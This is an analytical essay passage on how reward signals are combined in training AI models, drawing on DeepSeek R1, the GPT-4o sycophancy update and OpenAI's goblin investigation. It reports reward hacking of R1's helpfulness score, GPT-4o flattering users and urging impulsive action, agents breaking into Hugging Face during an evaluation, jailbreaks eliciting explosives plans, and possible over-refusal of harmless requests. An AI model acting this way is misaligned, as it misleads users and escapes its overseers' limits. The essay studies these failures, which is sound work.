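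DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, with two equally weighted rewards, one for correct answers and one for using the required format. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because it had found that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which neither reward discouraged.

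For R1, DeepSeek added a third reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. The paper's supplement reports a test of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more as training continued, whereas the model trained with it kept to one language, did about as well in mathematics and did slightly worse at coding. Such controlled comparisons are rare in accounts of deployed assistants. Although the objective was readability rather than safety, the result agrees with the theory, because the objective got worse when neglected and adding a term for it prevented the decline with a small loss elsewhere.

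R1's last stage of reinforcement learning also included helpfulness and harmlessness. Guo and colleagues write the total as

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The reasoning reward covers problems with checkable answers, and the general reward covers other requests. Each general request comes from either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and its response gets only the matching score, so the formula involves no tradeoff between a response's helpfulness and its safety. The table applies Meta's and DeepSeek's rules to the three answers to the risky request. It leaves out the format and language rewards, which could be the same for all three.

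| Rule | A: full harmful answer | B: refusal | C: partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, tagged prompt | 0 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2, untagged prompt | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, safety dataset | 0 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1, helpfulness dataset | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both companies set the balance mainly by sorting prompts, but DeepSeek's formula has no minimum safety score to guard against sorting errors. If a dangerous request ended up in the helpfulness dataset, a complete, harmful answer would earn the highest reward. A useful answer to a harmless question placed in the safety dataset would earn no more than an equally safe but useless one. The proportion of prompts in each dataset takes the place of an explicit weight.

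DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but scored safety on both the reasoning and the summary. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses ranked by another DeepSeek model, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

In one training run of about 700 steps, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems from the Codeforces competition site. DeepSeek describes this as reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited flaws in the helpfulness score. DeepSeek therefore used the learned rewards for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Over that whole stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow general instructions, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its mathematics and coding results improved only slightly.

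Guo and colleagues rate R1's safety as moderate without a separate risk-control system, about the same as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher with one. They also warn that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning makes such plans more workable. The rating applies to the finished model, after several stages of supervised and reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence of how the reward formula affects safety.

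### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

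OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy in GPT-4o to focusing too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that OpenAI rates responses with several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. When choosing signals, OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published guidelines, and whether users like them.

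OpenAI's update added another reward signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what the primary signal was or publish any of the signals' weights.

As in the earlier GRPO example, a new signal can weaken an old one whose weight stays the same. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on user approval. If the primary signal has a weight of 1, the flattering reply earns more total reward when the weight on approval is above 0.4 (0.2 / 0.5). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the mistake as putting heavier weights on user satisfaction. Adding a thumbs signal fits that description, but OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether it also changed any existing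 weights.

This case can be read as a failure of a weighted sum. The new signal sometimes favoured agreement, and the other signals no longer offset it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, argues that this kind of user feedback inherently encourages sycophancy. If so, reducing its weight would help, but some pressure towards flattery would remain. A developer could instead add the sycophancy penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived.

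The case can also be read as support for a strong primary reward. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, but the primary signal had apparently limited it. By the covariance rule, this would mean that sycophantic responses tended to score worse on that signal. A developer who accepts this reading would be wary of adding signals that reduce the influence of a broad reward that already works.

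Neither reading shows that a dominant reward is safer than a weighted sum. OpenAI describes combining several weighted signals as its normal method, so the comparison is between two mixtures, and OpenAI has not published results for the primary signal alone. The benefit of a dominant reward would also depend on which signal dominated. If user approval had dominated, the result might well have been worse, as the experiments of Williams and colleagues suggest.

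OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and added fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought each might have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. In some cases memory made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI's checks before release also failed. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The user test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings. If users approve of flattery, a model trained to win approval will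 do well on such a test even if it has only become more flattering.

To remedy the problem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and sometimes to give volunteers early access. These changes to testing and release could catch another sycophantic model, whatever combination of rewards produced it.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

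In a later investigation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' new habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a single reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit was most common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions per response were nearly 80 times as frequent as in the rest of ChatGPT.

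OpenAI compared responses to the same training task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour responses with the words. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But as training continued, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI then used some of the model's responses as examples for supervised training, which probably reinforced the habit.

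OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

Although the goblin habit is not a safety failure, its spread shows that a reward limited to one kind of prompt can change behavior on others. This matters for any reward mix that varies by prompt. Meta and DeepSeek rewarded different qualities on different prompts, and ArmoRM's gate changes its weights with the prompt. An assistant trained this way could start refusing harmless requests because it learned to refuse on safety prompts, or comply with dangerous ones because it learned to comply on helpfulness prompts.

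OpenAI has been less specific about the rewards used to train GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, than about those for GPT-5, whose safe-completion training multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and lists improvements ranging from its pre-training data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". Better grading could mean a new score, a more accurate grader or a different weight, and each would have different implications for the choice between a dominant reward and a weighted sum.

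OpenAI also trained Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so the balance between helpfulness and safety depends partly on who is asking. This could help with requests like the nurse's question about a painkiller, but only if the flags are accurate. OpenAI may have trained this behaviour with a reward that varied by user, with supervised examples or with both.

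METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It used the time to strengthen isolation and network controls, expand monitoring and tighten its alignment requirements. It delayed some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements for the training environments.

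Isolation limits what an agent can do, and monitoring helps people notice misbehaviour, whatever reward the agent learned from. Tighter alignment requirements might include a change to the reward, but eWeek's description doesn't specify one. An agent might break into a system because its task reward favoured doing so, as in Shen's experiments, because a safety score had too little weight, or because its training never covered such a situation. The break-in is therefore not evidence for or against either reward design.

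### Why a deployed failure rarely identifies the cause

A detailed account written after a failure can't replace a controlled comparison. OpenAI named three changes in the GPT-4o update: the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, so testing them one at a time might not reproduce the failure. To separate their individual and combined effects, OpenAI would need eight versions of the model, one for each combination of included and omitted changes. It could then tell whether the thumbs signal was responsible, but not whether adding the signals was the wrong way to combine them. To test that, it would also have to keep the same signals and try other rules, such as multiplying them or setting a minimum for the primary signal.

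The goblin investigation found a specific reward because a program can count a word and compare otherwise similar responses. Sycophancy would be harder to study this way. Agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour, so a program would have to check whether the user is right as well as how the response is worded. Rare dangerous actions are harder still to study this way, because the training records may contain too few examples to compare.

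The behaviour users see also depends on filters and system prompts, not only on the trained policy. DeepSeek rates R1 as safer with its risk-control system than without it, and OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o problem by changing the system prompt, which altered the assistant's behaviour without changing its reward. A harmful answer may therefore result from a missing filter or a poor instruction, and a policy that seems safe in a product might have complied with harmful requests without these safeguards.

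Developers are also more likely to investigate failures that users notice. Even though GPT-5.1's goblin habit was easy to see, OpenAI's explanation came more than five months after the model's launch. If a reward mixture made an assistant slightly more willing to help with rare dangerous requests, there might be no complaints to prompt an investigation. Developers also have little reason to publish a report on a mixture that prevents harm without anyone noticing. OpenAI described the restraining effect of GPT-4o's primary signal only when it explained how an update had weakened it.
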